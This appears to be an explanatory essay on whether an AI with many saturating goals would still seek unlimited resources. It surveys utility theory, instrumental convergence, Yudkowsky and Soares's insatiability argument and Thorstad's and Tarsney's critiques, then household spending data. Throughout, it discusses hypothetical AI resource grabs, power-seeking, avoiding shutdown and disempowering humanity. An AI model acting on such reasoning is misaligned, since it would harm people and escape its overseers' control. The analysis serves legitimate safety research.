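# Whether an agent with many saturating goals still seeks unlimited resources

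## What it means for a goal to saturate

In economics and decision theory, a goal saturates when getting more of what the agent wants makes little or no further difference to it. On a hot day, for example, the first litre of water matters enormously and the fiftieth hardly at all. Many human wants seem to work this way. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) dispute the natural assumption that an agent with only such wants would at some point have enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one goal that never saturates is enough to make an agent want everything. The word "saturate" is also used for several different mathematical forms, and agents built on them behave quite differently when they could get more.

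A utility function gives each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. The expected number is the average over the possible results, each weighted by its probability. The numbers need not correspond to any feeling, and the agent need not calculate them.

A gardener has W litres of rainwater and two beds. Each litre on the tomatoes adds 3 units of utility up to the tenth litre, and nothing after that. Each litre on the flowers adds 1 unit up to the twentieth, and nothing after that. The gardener's utility function has two parts, called terms, one for each bed. The extra utility from one more litre is its marginal utility, which for the tomatoes is 3 up to the tenth litre and 0 after that. A level beyond which more adds exactly nothing is a plateau, which economists call a bliss point or satiation point.

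The value of resources, V(W), is the highest total utility the agent can get by dividing W among its goals. If the gardener has 6 litres of water, all of it goes to the tomatoes and V is 18. With 15 litres, the tomatoes get ten and the flowers get five, and V is 35. At 30 litres V reaches 50, and more water doesn't raise it. The marginal value of water therefore starts at 3, falls to 1, and ends at 0, because each new litre is worth whatever its best remaining use would add. If the gardener also has a pond that improves by 0.01 units with every litre, however large it gets, V keeps rising beyond 30 litres, at a three-hundredth of its original rate.

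### Five shapes

Few goals saturate as abruptly as the tomato bed. Five simple curves cover most of what economists and AI researchers mean by diminishing returns. They are easier to compare if all five have the same scale, 100 units of resources, and the agent spends everything on a single goal. All five then start with a marginal utility of 0.01 per unit and differ only in how it falls.

| Shape | Utility of W | Ceiling | Marginal utility at W = 1,000 | Marginal utility at W = 1,000,000 |
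|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | min(W/100, 1) | 1, reached at W = 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−W/100) | 1, never reached | about 5 in 10 million | practically 0 |
| Hyperbolic | W/(100 + W) | 1, never reached | about 8 in 100,000 | about 1 in 10 billion |
| Logarithm | ln(1 + W/100) | none | about 9 in 10,000 | about 1 in a million |
| Linear | W/100 | none | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first three terms are bounded, meaning their utility can never exceed some ceiling. The exponential approaches its ceiling very fast, since every further 100 units shrinks the remaining gap by a factor of about 2.7. Economists call this form constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), and it appears in proposals for paying AI systems. The hyperbolic curve approaches its ceiling much more slowly, and cutting the gap to a tenth takes roughly ten times the resources. The logarithm has no ceiling, though it grows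 so slowly that people often speak of it as if it had one. Once W is large, each doubling adds about 0.69, however large W gets.

A bounded goal may never be fully met. At W = 1,000, the exponential agent has reached 99.995% of the upper limit of its utility, and the hyperbolic agent has reached about 91%. Both still prefer 1,001 units to 1,000, though an onlooker might well describe them as satisfied. Only a goal with a plateau can leave an agent with nothing more to gain, and not every bounded goal has one.

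In the exponential case, an agent that computed its utility in ordinary double-precision arithmetic would get exactly 1 for any W above about 3,750, because the remaining gap would be lost to rounding. Its utility would therefore plateau in practice, even though the function its designers wrote down never reaches 1.

### Free, priced and risky acquisition

How much these tiny slopes matter depends on what the agent has to do to get more.

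Free acquisition means taking resources without giving anything up. An agent has a reason to do this whenever V is still rising, however slowly, so an agent with any of the last four shapes takes the extra unit at W = 1,000 and again at W = 1,000,000. The plateau agent is indifferent, so it has no reason either to take the unit or to leave it for somebody else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general point as an inequality. If an agent gains new options and keeps all its old ones without losing anything else, the best expected value it can attain does not fall, though it may not rise. The paper adds that real acquisition takes time, changes the surroundings and may provoke a response, and that the calculation should include all of these. Strictly free resources are therefore probably rare.

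When acquiring resources means giving up something else the agent values, the size of the slope matters. The agent acquires another unit only while the marginal utility exceeds the utility it gives up. Suppose each unit requires giving up a millionth of a unit of utility. The plateau agent stops at W = 100, the exponential agent at about 920, the hyperbolic agent at 9,900 and the logarithmic agent at about a million. The linear agent never stops. If the sacrifice per unit falls a hundredfold, the exponential agent moves up only to about 1,380, while the hyperbolic agent goes to 99,900 and the logarithmic agent to about 100 million. Two agents with bounded utility that look equally content at modest levels of wealth can therefore end up with very different amounts once resources become easy to acquire.

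Having to give something up to get new resources restrains a nearly satisfied agent only when the agent still values what it would sacrifice. For example, it might have to make an effort it dislikes, break a rule it cares about, or risk losing what it has. If it can instead trade away old resources for which it has little remaining use, it gives up almost nothing.

The ceiling matters for the last item, risky acquisition, in which the agent gambles what it has to get more. Suppose an agent with 1,000 units can stake all of them on a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prize. The linear agent accepts if the prize is above a million units. No prize is large enough for the three bounded agents, because even infinite resources would be worth at most 1, and a thousandth of that is far less than the value of what they already have. The hyperbolic agent stakes everything only if its chance of winning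 is better than about 91%, and the exponential agent only if its chance of losing is below about 1 in 22,000.

With unbounded utility, by contrast, a large enough prize would justify the gamble at any positive chance of success, provided that failure loses only a finite amount of utility. The game theorist Robert Aumann found this hard to accept. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises the argument: if utility were unbounded, some prize would make a gamble at any odds, with death as the alternative, preferable to a long and happy life. Logarithmic utility is unbounded, but an agent with it would be cautious in practice. To take the one-in-a-thousand gamble above, it would need a prize of about 10^1043 units, which is more than the observable universe contains if a unit is anything like a kilogram or a joule.

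A ceiling on utility also doesn't fully determine how much risk an agent will take. If both bounded agents are offered a fair coin flip with an unlimited prize, the exponential agent never stakes more than about 69 units, whether it holds a thousand or a million. The hyperbolic agent stakes up to roughly half of whatever it has.

### Why decision theorists have wanted a ceiling

The argument for bounded utility began with the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in 1713. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n dollars if that happens on flip n. Three times in four the player wins no more than $4. But each possible result adds one dollar to the expected winnings (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8 and so on), so the total is infinite, and a player who maximised expected money would pay any finite price to enter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The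 St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the replies. Gabriel Cramér suggested in 1728 that beyond ten or twenty million coins more money makes no difference to a sensible person, so utility plateaus there. If the plateau is at 2^24 dollars, about 17 million, the game is worth $25. Cramér also tried a square root, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm. Both give the game a finite value without capping utility. In 1934 Karl Menger showed that if the prizes are raised so that their *utility* doubles with each flip, the expected utility is infinite again. This can be done with any unbounded utility function, but a bounded one limits how high the utility of a prize can go, so it can't keep doubling. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational agent's utility should be bounded.

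A second argument for bounded utility came from the foundations of the theory. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage listed a set of conditions on rational preference and proved that anyone who meets them acts as if maximising expected utility, using their own subjective probabilities. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts how Savage and Peter Fishburn later discovered that these conditions also force utility to be bounded, which Savage had not foreseen. This happens because Savage required the agent to rank every conceivable gamble, including St Petersburg games. A version of that game that pays one unit more however the coin lands is plainly better than the original, but with unbounded utility both have infinite expected value, so maximising expected utility does not rank the better game higher.

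The Stanford entry extends this result to the older axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which seems to go too far. The entry relies on their continuity axiom, which rules out a single outcome of infinite value but allows an endless series of better and better outcomes of finite value. For example, an agent whose utility equals the number of paperclips has unbounded utility, even though no pile of paperclips has infinite value to it.

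Savage's conditions are also disputed. Wakker keeps unbounded utility by dropping one of them, the requirement that the agent can rank every gamble against every other. *Utility need not be bounded* attributes the bound to the way these axiom systems handle infinite games, and offers a modified set that allows both bounded and unbounded utility functions. The forum essay *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends bounded utility with a construction by the philosopher Vann McGee, an infinite series of bets that are each favourable to an agent with unbounded utility but together guarantee it a loss. McGee conceded that nobody will ever face infinitely many bets. A reader replied that this is the familiar puzzle of the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 …, which goes to plus or minus infinity depending on how the terms are grouped, and that mathematicians do not respond by supposing there is a largest number.

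The case for bounded utility is respectable but falls some way short of a proof. It concerns how a rational agent should treat small chances of very large payoffs. Any of the three bounded shapes would satisfy Arrow, including the hyperbolic one, under which an agent keeps buying resources for a very long time if the price is low enough.

### Resources as a means to almost any goal

The modern worry about AI and resources goes back partly to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives". *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defined these as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and listed acquiring resources among them. The talk on the paper (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) explained that space, time, free energy and matter help with almost all goals. The standard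 example is a chess robot. In a later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. But its utility function rewards winning *as many games as possible*. That goal is linear, or close to it, so the example shows what an agent with an insatiable goal would do, but not what an agent with a saturating goal would do. The restatement also hedges a little, saying that more resources "usually" lead to better outcomes.

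*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) directly addresses saturating goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He calls this instrumental convergence. He gives two reasons why it could apply to resources. First, mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including backups and defences for an agent that cares only about its home planet. Second, expansion would take far less effort once an agent could build a self-reproducing space probe. Launching one would be enough to colonise a large part of the observable universe, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were worth very little. Bostrom adds that impatience would not stop the agent, because an agent that discounts the future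 discounts the resources needed for a later probe by the same factor as the benefit.

In the vocabulary above, this is an argument that priced acquisition becomes close to free acquisition. It succeeds if the price falls faster than marginal utility, which depends on the shape of the goal. A hyperbolic goal requires only a hundredfold drop in price for each tenfold increase in holdings. An exponential goal requires the price to fall by a factor of 2.7 for every further 100 units, so the price must very soon be effectively zero. Bostrom seems aware of the condition. He writes in a footnote that even an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so", and he accepts in the main text that agents without cheap technology, or with rivals of similar power, may not find expansion worthwhile.

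Later philosophers have questioned whether the general claim holds. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that J. Dmitri Gallow accepts some convergent aims but doubts that power is one of them, and that David Thorstad finds the existing mathematical theorems too weak for the conclusions people draw from them. Tarsney himself assumes total ignorance of the agent's goals and treats its utility function as random. Power is useful for most such functions, though it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction is more precise for agents with a real chance at near-absolute power. The model contains only finitely many outcomes, so every utility function in it is bounded, which means that a bound on utility is not enough to remove the incentive to seek power.

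## The claim that one insatiable goal is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advanced AI to want many things at once. Their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* starts with the human want for oxygen. Divers whose gear fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air stop thinking about it, and hardly anyone keeps a growing stockpile of canisters. Wealth, pleasant experiences and the admiration of peers are harder to get enough of. Yudkowsky and Soares also hope that most people would keep improving the world for a long time if they kept seeing ways to do it that looked "easy and cheap and fun". A person who wants both oxygen and a better world has an insatiable set of preferences overall, even though the want for oxygen can be satisfied.

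They argue that the same goes for an AI. The output of one nuclear power plant might satisfy nearly all of its goals, but if a single goal isn't perfectly satisfied, the AI "will prefer to use all of the universe's remaining resources" on that one. They add that the messier and more complicated the goals are, the more likely it is that at least one will be difficult or impossible to satisfy fully. They also say that an AI could use unlimited resources to make sure it has achieved a goal, if it is never certain that it has, or to build defences, if it wants to protect something forever.

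*Mild optimization*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, states the idea more generally. If for every prospect there is a better one that takes one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule), that is enough to make an agent use up all the energy in the universe, no matter how small each improvement is.

### What adding goals together proves

Suppose the agent's utility is a sum of finitely many terms, u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ), where xᵢ is what it spends on goal i, and more spending never makes a term worse. If every term has a plateau, there is some finite amount of resources that reaches all of them, and V(W) is flat from there on. If even one term has no plateau, V never goes flat for good. The agent can keep its best division of W as it is and put anything new into that term, whose utility sooner or later rises while no other term falls. So Yudkowsky and Soares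 are right about the sum. (With infinitely many goals, V might keep rising even if each had a plateau, because the costs of reaching them could add up to infinity.)

If every term in the sum is bounded, V is bounded too, because it can't exceed the total of the terms' upper limits. Once V is close to that total, an agent can still be insatiable in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense but have almost nothing left to gain.

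The table describes an agent with fifty goals and varies only the fiftieth. Each of the other forty-nine gives 1 unit of utility, spread evenly over its first 100 units of resources, and nothing after that, so satisfying all forty-nine takes 4,900 units of resources. The exponential and hyperbolic curves are the ones from the previous table, with a ceiling of 1. The faint linear goal gives a hundred-millionth of a unit of utility per unit of resources, without limit.

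| Fiftieth goal | Always takes free resources? | Stops buying at a price of a millionth of a unit of utility | Stops buying at a price of a billionth | Prize for which it stakes everything at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau at 100 | no, only up to 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | none is large enough |
| Exponential | yes | about 5,820 | about 6,510 | none is large enough |
| Hyperbolic | yes | 14,800 | about 321,000 | none is large enough |
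| Faint linear | yes | 4,900 | never | about 4.9 trillion units |

All three agents without a plateau take whatever is free, but otherwise they have little in common. The faint linear agent buys nothing for its fiftieth goal at the higher price and everything available at the lower one. It is also the only one that would ever take the long-odds gamble. If an agent's fiftieth goal is bounded, having many well-supplied goals makes it less willing to gamble them all on the one that is still unsatisfied. With 4,900 units, such an agent would be risking 49 units of utility to gain at most 1, so it would stake everything only if its chance of winning were above 98%.

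The argument therefore shows only that the agent would take more resources when doing so requires no sacrifice or risk. Whether it would make sacrifices or take risks for more depends on the shape and weight of the remaining goal, and the supplement gives no reason to expect one shape over another. Its human examples mostly concern opportunities that require little sacrifice. Even the oxygen example is less clear than it looks, because people who don't hoard canisters may get no value from more oxygen, or they may find canisters heavy and expensive. An observer couldn't tell which without seeing whether they would accept free canisters.

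*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, an earlier paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), presents a formal model that divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a utility function that sums over the regions' final states. The agent can take resources from one region and use them in another. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, taking resources from it yields at least as much as it uses up, and those resources allow any improvement elsewhere. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, but its final state can change the agent's utility by at most Δu, the agent still takes the resources whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than Δu.

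With bounded goals, Δu doesn't have to be large. An agent with a single hyperbolic goal and a million units of resources has only about 0.0001 units of utility left to gain. If stripping the region where people live would lower its utility by more than that, nothing it could find there would be worth taking. With a linear goal, a large enough amount of resources would outweigh any fixed amount of concern.

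Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Burning any bit gives it one unit of energy, and turning a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. The agent burns practically every bit in a region it is indifferent to, provided the regions it cares about contain enough 0s to use the energy on. But if that region has eight bits and there are only three 0s to change, burning three of the eight gives the agent everything it wants. It is then indifferent to whether the other five are burned. So even this agent's goal can be fully satisfied, and the result that it burns practically every bit depends on its being far from that point.

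The paper argues that anyone who thinks a powerful AI with no interest in people would leave them alone must show that the resources of their region are not worth the trouble of collecting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible, since a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds around 100 million joules in living matter. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. An AI that had enclosed the Sun would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the energy it collected if it left the Earth its sunlight. That is the same share as $77 of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks.

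This is a good answer to people who expect mercy merely because the universe is large. Even if sparing the Earth took few of an agent's resources, the agent would still need a reason to do it. But a very slight preference for leaving the Earth alone would be enough, at least in an agent whose other goals are close to their ceilings. The supplement compares people to chimpanzees, which are endangered mainly because people want land and wood and don't care enough about the animals living there. *Resources for Chapter 5*, the index page for this part of the supplement, lists as a central point that AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount". The danger to people depends at least as much on that premise as on insatiability.

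### More goals, and costlier ones

The supplement gives no figures for its claim about messy goals, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Suppose each goal has a 5% chance of being insatiable, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n goals is insatiable is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which first exceeds 50% at 14 goals and reaches 92% at 50.

This result depends largely on the goals being independent. If one common cause determines the shape of all fifty goals, they are either all satiable or all insatiable, and the chance that at least one is insatiable stays at about 5%. If the goals fall into ten families of five, with a separate cause for each family, the chance is 40%. Common causes are quite plausible. A designer might pass every goal through the same capped function, or the agent's arithmetic might round away all gains below a certain size. A shared cause could also make every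 goal insatiable, but the number of goals would hardly matter then either.

The 5% is also an invented number, and a reasonable guess would depend on what counts as insatiable. Smooth curves usually have no exact plateau, so 5% is probably far too low if any goal without one counts, but it could easily be too high if only unbounded goals count. The counting argument is therefore more convincing as a case that an agent would acquire resources when it gives up nothing to get them than as a case that it would make sacrifices or gamble without limit.

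The philosopher David Thorstad objects more generally to this style of argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who shuffle an agent's values among the possible outcomes in every possible way and show that most shuffles favour keeping options open. Since shutdown closes off nearly all options, they conclude that most such agents would tend to avoid it. Thorstad replies with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Most ways of shuffling his values over those four options favour a crime, and adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion. But a longer list would not make him more likely to have become a criminal, because his values came from upbringing and moral learning rather than from shuffling.

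He also shows how much such a count depends on how one divides up the options. Suppose one replaces the single state of being switched off with a large network of harmless states, such as stages in counting sheep. If the agent can move between these states but never leave the network, the theorem's reasoning implies that most agents would go and count sheep for ever. Accepting this conclusion would give the danger an easy remedy. One could instead say that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the number of options was never a good guide to its behaviour.

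Likewise, the probability that an AI has an insatiable goal depends on what training does to its goals, and we can't infer it from the large number of possible goals. That doesn't mean the probability is low. *AI agents have contextual utility functions*, a forum essay, goes further and calls the number of goals an agent has irrelevant. It describes an agent as monomaniacal if its utility function never changes, whether that function covers one thing or a thousand. An agent whose priorities changed with its circumstances might pursue an insatiable goal only some of the time, but if it expected the goal to return, it would have a reason to gather resources in advance.

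The supplement mentions goals that are "difficult or impossible" to satisfy, and the difficult ones need a separate calculation. Suppose every goal has a plateau, but some plateaus take far more resources to reach than others. Suppose also that these requirements follow a power law, so the chance that a goal requires more than c is (c₀/c)^β, where c₀ is the minimum any goal requires. A smaller tail exponent β means more goals with very large requirements. Among n goals, the largest requirement will typically be near the level that only one goal in n exceeds. Setting (c₀/c)^β equal to 1/n gives c = c₀ × n^(1/β).

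Among a hundred goals, the one that needs the most resources takes about 10 times the base amount if β is 2, 100 times if β is 1, and 10,000 times if β is 0.5. When β is 2, the hundred goals together take around 200 times the base amount, so the largest accounts for a small part of the total. When β is 0.5, it accounts for roughly half. If resource needs instead followed an exponential distribution, which rarely produces extreme values, the largest of a hundred goals would need only about five times the average.

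So messier goals do take more resources to satisfy, but how much more depends almost entirely on the tail. Suppose the base requirement is the output of one nuclear power plant, about a gigawatt. If β is 2, the most demanding of a hundred goals needs ten power plants. If β is 0.5, it needs 10,000 gigawatts, about half the power that humanity now uses from all sources. It would need the whole output of the Sun only if β were about 0.11. Goals with plateaus could thus be very bad for the Earth's other inhabitants long before they required anything close to the resources of the universe.

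### Other ways of combining goals

All this assumes that the agent adds its goals together, but it doesn't have to. Suppose the gardener now has only the tomatoes, which give 3 units of utility per litre up to the tenth litre, and the endless pond, which gives 0.01 per litre.

Now suppose the gardener judges the garden by its worst part, so that utility is the *smaller* of the two terms. The tomatoes can never score more than 30, and the pond reaches 30 at 3,000 litres, so water beyond a total of 3,010 litres adds nothing. One goal with a plateau has made the whole agent satiable, which is the reverse of what happens with a sum. This works only if the other goals can reach the level of that plateau. Capping the sum at, say, 40 also makes the agent stop at a finite amount of water, even with the pond included.

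If the scores are multiplied, the insatiable goal matters again. Once the tomatoes have their ten litres, every further litre in the pond adds 30 × 0.01, or 0.3, to the product, without limit. Like a sum, a product is bounded if all its factors are, but a single factor of zero makes the whole product zero. Suppose the gardener also cares about leaving the neighbour's water alone, and scores 1 for leaving it and 0 for taking it. A little over 100 stolen litres in the pond would make up for the theft if the scores were added, but no amount would if they were multiplied. This protection is weaker when the outcome is uncertain, because a plan with a 1% chance of ending in theft loses only 1% of its expected utility, and a slightly bigger pond makes up for that.

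The gardener could also rank the goals in strict order of priority, with the tomatoes first and the pond used only to break ties. Once the tomatoes have all the water they can use, the gardener would still always want more for the pond, but wouldn't give up even one tomato for a lake. The pond would get no water if the tomatoes' utility kept rising towards its ceiling without reaching it, and the tomatoes would get none if the pond were ranked first. An ordinary utility function can't represent these preferences, because a single number can't give one goal a priority that no amount of a lower goal outweighs. The agent needs a list of numbers, which it compares in order of priority.

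The argument therefore requires that more of the insatiable goal makes things better even when all the other goals are fully satisfied. This holds if the agent adds the goals' utilities or ranks the goals in strict priority, and also if it multiplies the utilities and none is zero, but not if it takes their minimum. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises a related complaint against Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. He points out that philosophers and economists have long worried about agents that sacrifice one party to benefit others, and have proposed bounded utilities, risk aversion and absolute constraints to prevent such sacrifices. He asks why a superintelligent agent should have simpler preferences. Bounded utilities would help with sacrifices in which the agent loses something it values, but they would not stop it from acquiring resources when it loses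 nothing by doing so. Preventing that would require a constraint or a different way of combining goals.

### How much power, and at whose expense

An agent might also value something that getting more resources would damage. Thorstad separates three claims that are often conflated in arguments about power-seeking AI: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and, the strongest, that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He accepts that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He notes that most people want a salary, but far fewer would seriously harm others for money, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

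The objection concerns what the agent would sacrifice for resources, assuming they are useful. Thorstad describes two ways an AI's values could be bad enough for it to disempower people. It might give too little weight to the harm of doing so, or it might have another goal that it could realistically advance so far that the benefit outweighed the harm. He calls the second "rapid swamping", which depends on the same comparison as Δu above, so a bounded goal close to its ceiling can't swamp even a fairly mild concern for people.

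Thorstad is fairly optimistic that trained AIs will have enough concern of this sort. To support this, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise an appalling plan, which is some evidence against the idea of an AI that takes every instruction literally. It is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do with real power and a strong reason to use it.

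Tarsney shows that an agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach a position where it keeps all its current options and can also shift the probabilities a little further in every direction. The risk it will accept may be minute. If the agent already expects 99% of the highest utility possible, it will risk at most a 1% chance of ending with nothing, even for absolute power. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very serious drawbacks.

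He also shows that the kind of power an agent wants depends on how easy it is to please. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. An easily pleased agent, which values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, does better by ruling out the bad outcome, for an expected utility of 1, than by boosting a good one, for about 0.92. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 does better by boosting the good outcome, for 0.25, than by ruling out a bad one, for about 0.11. An agent with many nearly satisfied goals is more like the easily pleased one, so it would mostly want protection from a few bad outcomes. Whether that threatens anybody depends on where it thinks those outcomes come from.

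Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from somebody else. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends order a pizza, and each is so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. All of them have absolute power over the pizza. This changes when agents want incompatible things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves the question of exactly when seeking power means disempowering others to later work. His results are compatible with Thorstad's objection. They show that it is reasonable to assume by default that an agent wants power if we know nothing about it. Thorstad denies that anyone has shown that the agents people actually train would want power strongly enough to override everything else.

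### If the AI can be satisfied, or is merely lazy

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that even an AI that could be fully satisfied might need the resources of a solar system or a galaxy to get there. It might see people as competitors for those resources, or as a source of threats, above all because they could build a rival superintelligence. Even if it saw them as neither, its work would begin on Earth, and the most direct way to reach the resources it wanted might be to strip the planet and leave it uninhabitable. It would not need to kill anyone to achieve its goals, but if it cared nothing for people, it might not bother to avoid killing them.

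These replies considerably weaken the comfort one might take from plateaus. The power-law calculation above gives an example, with goals that are entirely finite and still need half of humanity's power supply. The replies also rely more openly on the AI's indifference to people. An AI with a finite appetite and a modest wish to avoid harming anyone could get its solar system by a slightly slower route, since a delay would cost it very little. (Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even an AI that wanted to keep people around would treat them well.)

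Other researchers expect at least some of an AI's unintended goals to take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider satisfying such goals, as long as they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously, because refusing would needlessly turn a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. Satisfying these goals wouldn't remove an insatiable goal from the sum, but it would give the AI more to lose, as the forty-nine well-supplied goals in the table do.

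People who find the insatiability argument hasty often suggest making the AI lazy. Laziness differs from a plateau because a lazy agent may want a great deal but be reluctant to exert itself. *Can we just make it lazy?*, another page of the supplement, describes a very lazy person who sees an easy way to build a much harder-working mind and hand over all the work. Building it takes some effort once, but after that, acquiring resources takes the person almost none. The page sums this up as "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium", where satisficing means settling for any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares made the same point in 2016, noting that building a powerful sub-agent is a sure way to satisfice.

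Goals that plateau don't fully solve this problem either. Once the agent has everything it wants, it neither gains nor loses from whatever else its servant keeps collecting, so it has no reason to make the servant stop. To have one, it would need a further goal under which the servant's excesses were bad.

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall asking people who say they have no great ambitions to imagine a friendly genie that reliably grants what they really want and lists every side effect. They then ask whether these people could be talked into wiping out malaria. The question is a good way to show that lazy people aren't easily satisfied. But the genie has removed all the effort and nearly all the risk, so this is another case in which the agent gives up almost nothing to acquire more.

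They doubt that developers would train for laziness, because tenacious AI agents are more profitable. If a large international project did try, using practice problems that penalised the AI for doing more than necessary, they predict that the result would be a "surface patch". They expect it to fail once the AI was pushed to the point where it could cure cancer, or once the AI reflected on and modified itself. They describe the sum argument as their attempt at a valid simplification of a deeper reason that is harder to convey. They believe that planning that pushes the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than planning that pushes a little, stops at the right point and avoids building anything that would push harder.

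Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem so far. The claim is about which planners training tends to produce and which of them last, so the mathematics of sums can neither prove nor refute it. If they are right, it is difficult to get a very capable AI to keep a utility function with a plateau when it rewrites itself or builds a successor, even though such a function is no harder to write down than one without a plateau.

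## Households whose wants are met one by one

Calculations can show what an agent with many saturating goals ought to do, but not whether any real agent does it. Households are the best-studied candidate. They want food, warmth, clothes, company and hundreds of other things, and most of these wants seem to have a limit. For more than 150 years, statisticians have recorded what households choose to do with extra income.

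### Engel's law

In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel analysed the budgets of 199 Belgian working-class families. Families on poor relief spent 71% of their budget on what Engel called nourishment, poor families who managed without relief spent 67%, and comfortable families spent 62%. Engel concluded that the poorer a family is, the larger the share of its spending that goes on food. Later surveys have confirmed this so often that it is one of the best-established facts in economics, though Engel based it on only three averages and counted alcohol and tobacco as nourishment. Economists now call the relation between a household's income and its spending on one good an Engel curve.

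Chai and Moneta (2012), in *Back to Engel?*, sorted the spending recorded in British household surveys into Engel's categories. Among three-person households, the poorest tenth spent 62% of their budget on nourishment in 1960 and 38% in 2000, while the richest tenth spent 28% and 16% in those years. In the United States, food made up 13.0% of the average household's spending in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026).

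Poor households still spend a much larger share of their income on food than rich ones. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Food spending as a share of income declines as income rises* reports that in 2024 the fifth of American households with the lowest incomes spent 33.0% of their pre-tax income on food, the middle fifth 12.2% and the highest fifth 6.4%. The first figure would be only about half as large as a share of total spending, because the poorest fifth spend about twice their pre-tax income, presumably by drawing on savings or borrowing. In dollars, though, food spending rose with income, from $5,498 to $9,097 to $16,989. Some of that increase is because richer households tend to have more members. Even so, the want for food doesn't appear to be saturated.

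### A falling share without saturation

Economists usually measure this by income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on a good rises when income rises by 1%. A good is a necessity if its elasticity is between 0 and 1, so that its share of the budget falls as income grows, and a luxury if its elasticity is above 1. A good with a negative elasticity is inferior, meaning that people buy less of it as they get richer. The shape of a good's Engel curve determines which kind it is (Lewbel 2006, *Engel Curves*). Engel's Belgian families had an elasticity for nourishment of about 0.8, measured against total spending. If spending on a good stops rising as income grows, its elasticity is 0.

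The simplest utility function that makes budget shares shift in this way is the Stone-Geary form, after the economists Richard Stone and Roy Geary:

U = b₁ ln(x₁ − m₁) + b₂ ln(x₂ − m₂) + … + bₙ ln(xₙ − mₙ)

Here xᵢ is the amount of good i, mᵢ is the minimum the household needs, and the weights bᵢ add up to 1. The household first buys all the minimums and then spends the rest of its budget in the fixed proportions bᵢ. Suppose food has a minimum of $2,000 and a weight of 0.1, and everything else has no minimum and a weight of 0.9.

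| Total spending | Spent on food | Food's share | Elasticity of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $2,300 | 46% | 0.22 |
| $20,000 | $3,800 | 19% | 0.53 |
| $100,000 | $11,800 | 11.8% | 0.85 |
| $1,000,000 | $101,800 | 10.2% | 0.98 |

This household obeys Engel's law at every income, yet its want for food never saturates. Each term in its utility function is a logarithm, which has no ceiling, and it always spends ten cents of every extra dollar on food. Food even becomes less of a necessity as the household gets richer. So Engel's law by itself is no evidence that any want has a plateau, or even a ceiling. Evidence of that requires an Engel curve that goes flat.

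A flat food-spending curve doesn't prove that a household has all the food it wants, either. Suppose the household has another use for money whose marginal utility never falls. It will stop increasing its food budget once another dollar of food is worth less to it than a dollar spent on that other use, even though more food would still be worth something. The household would look satiated to a survey-taker, but it would still accept free food.

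### Whether spending on single goods levels off

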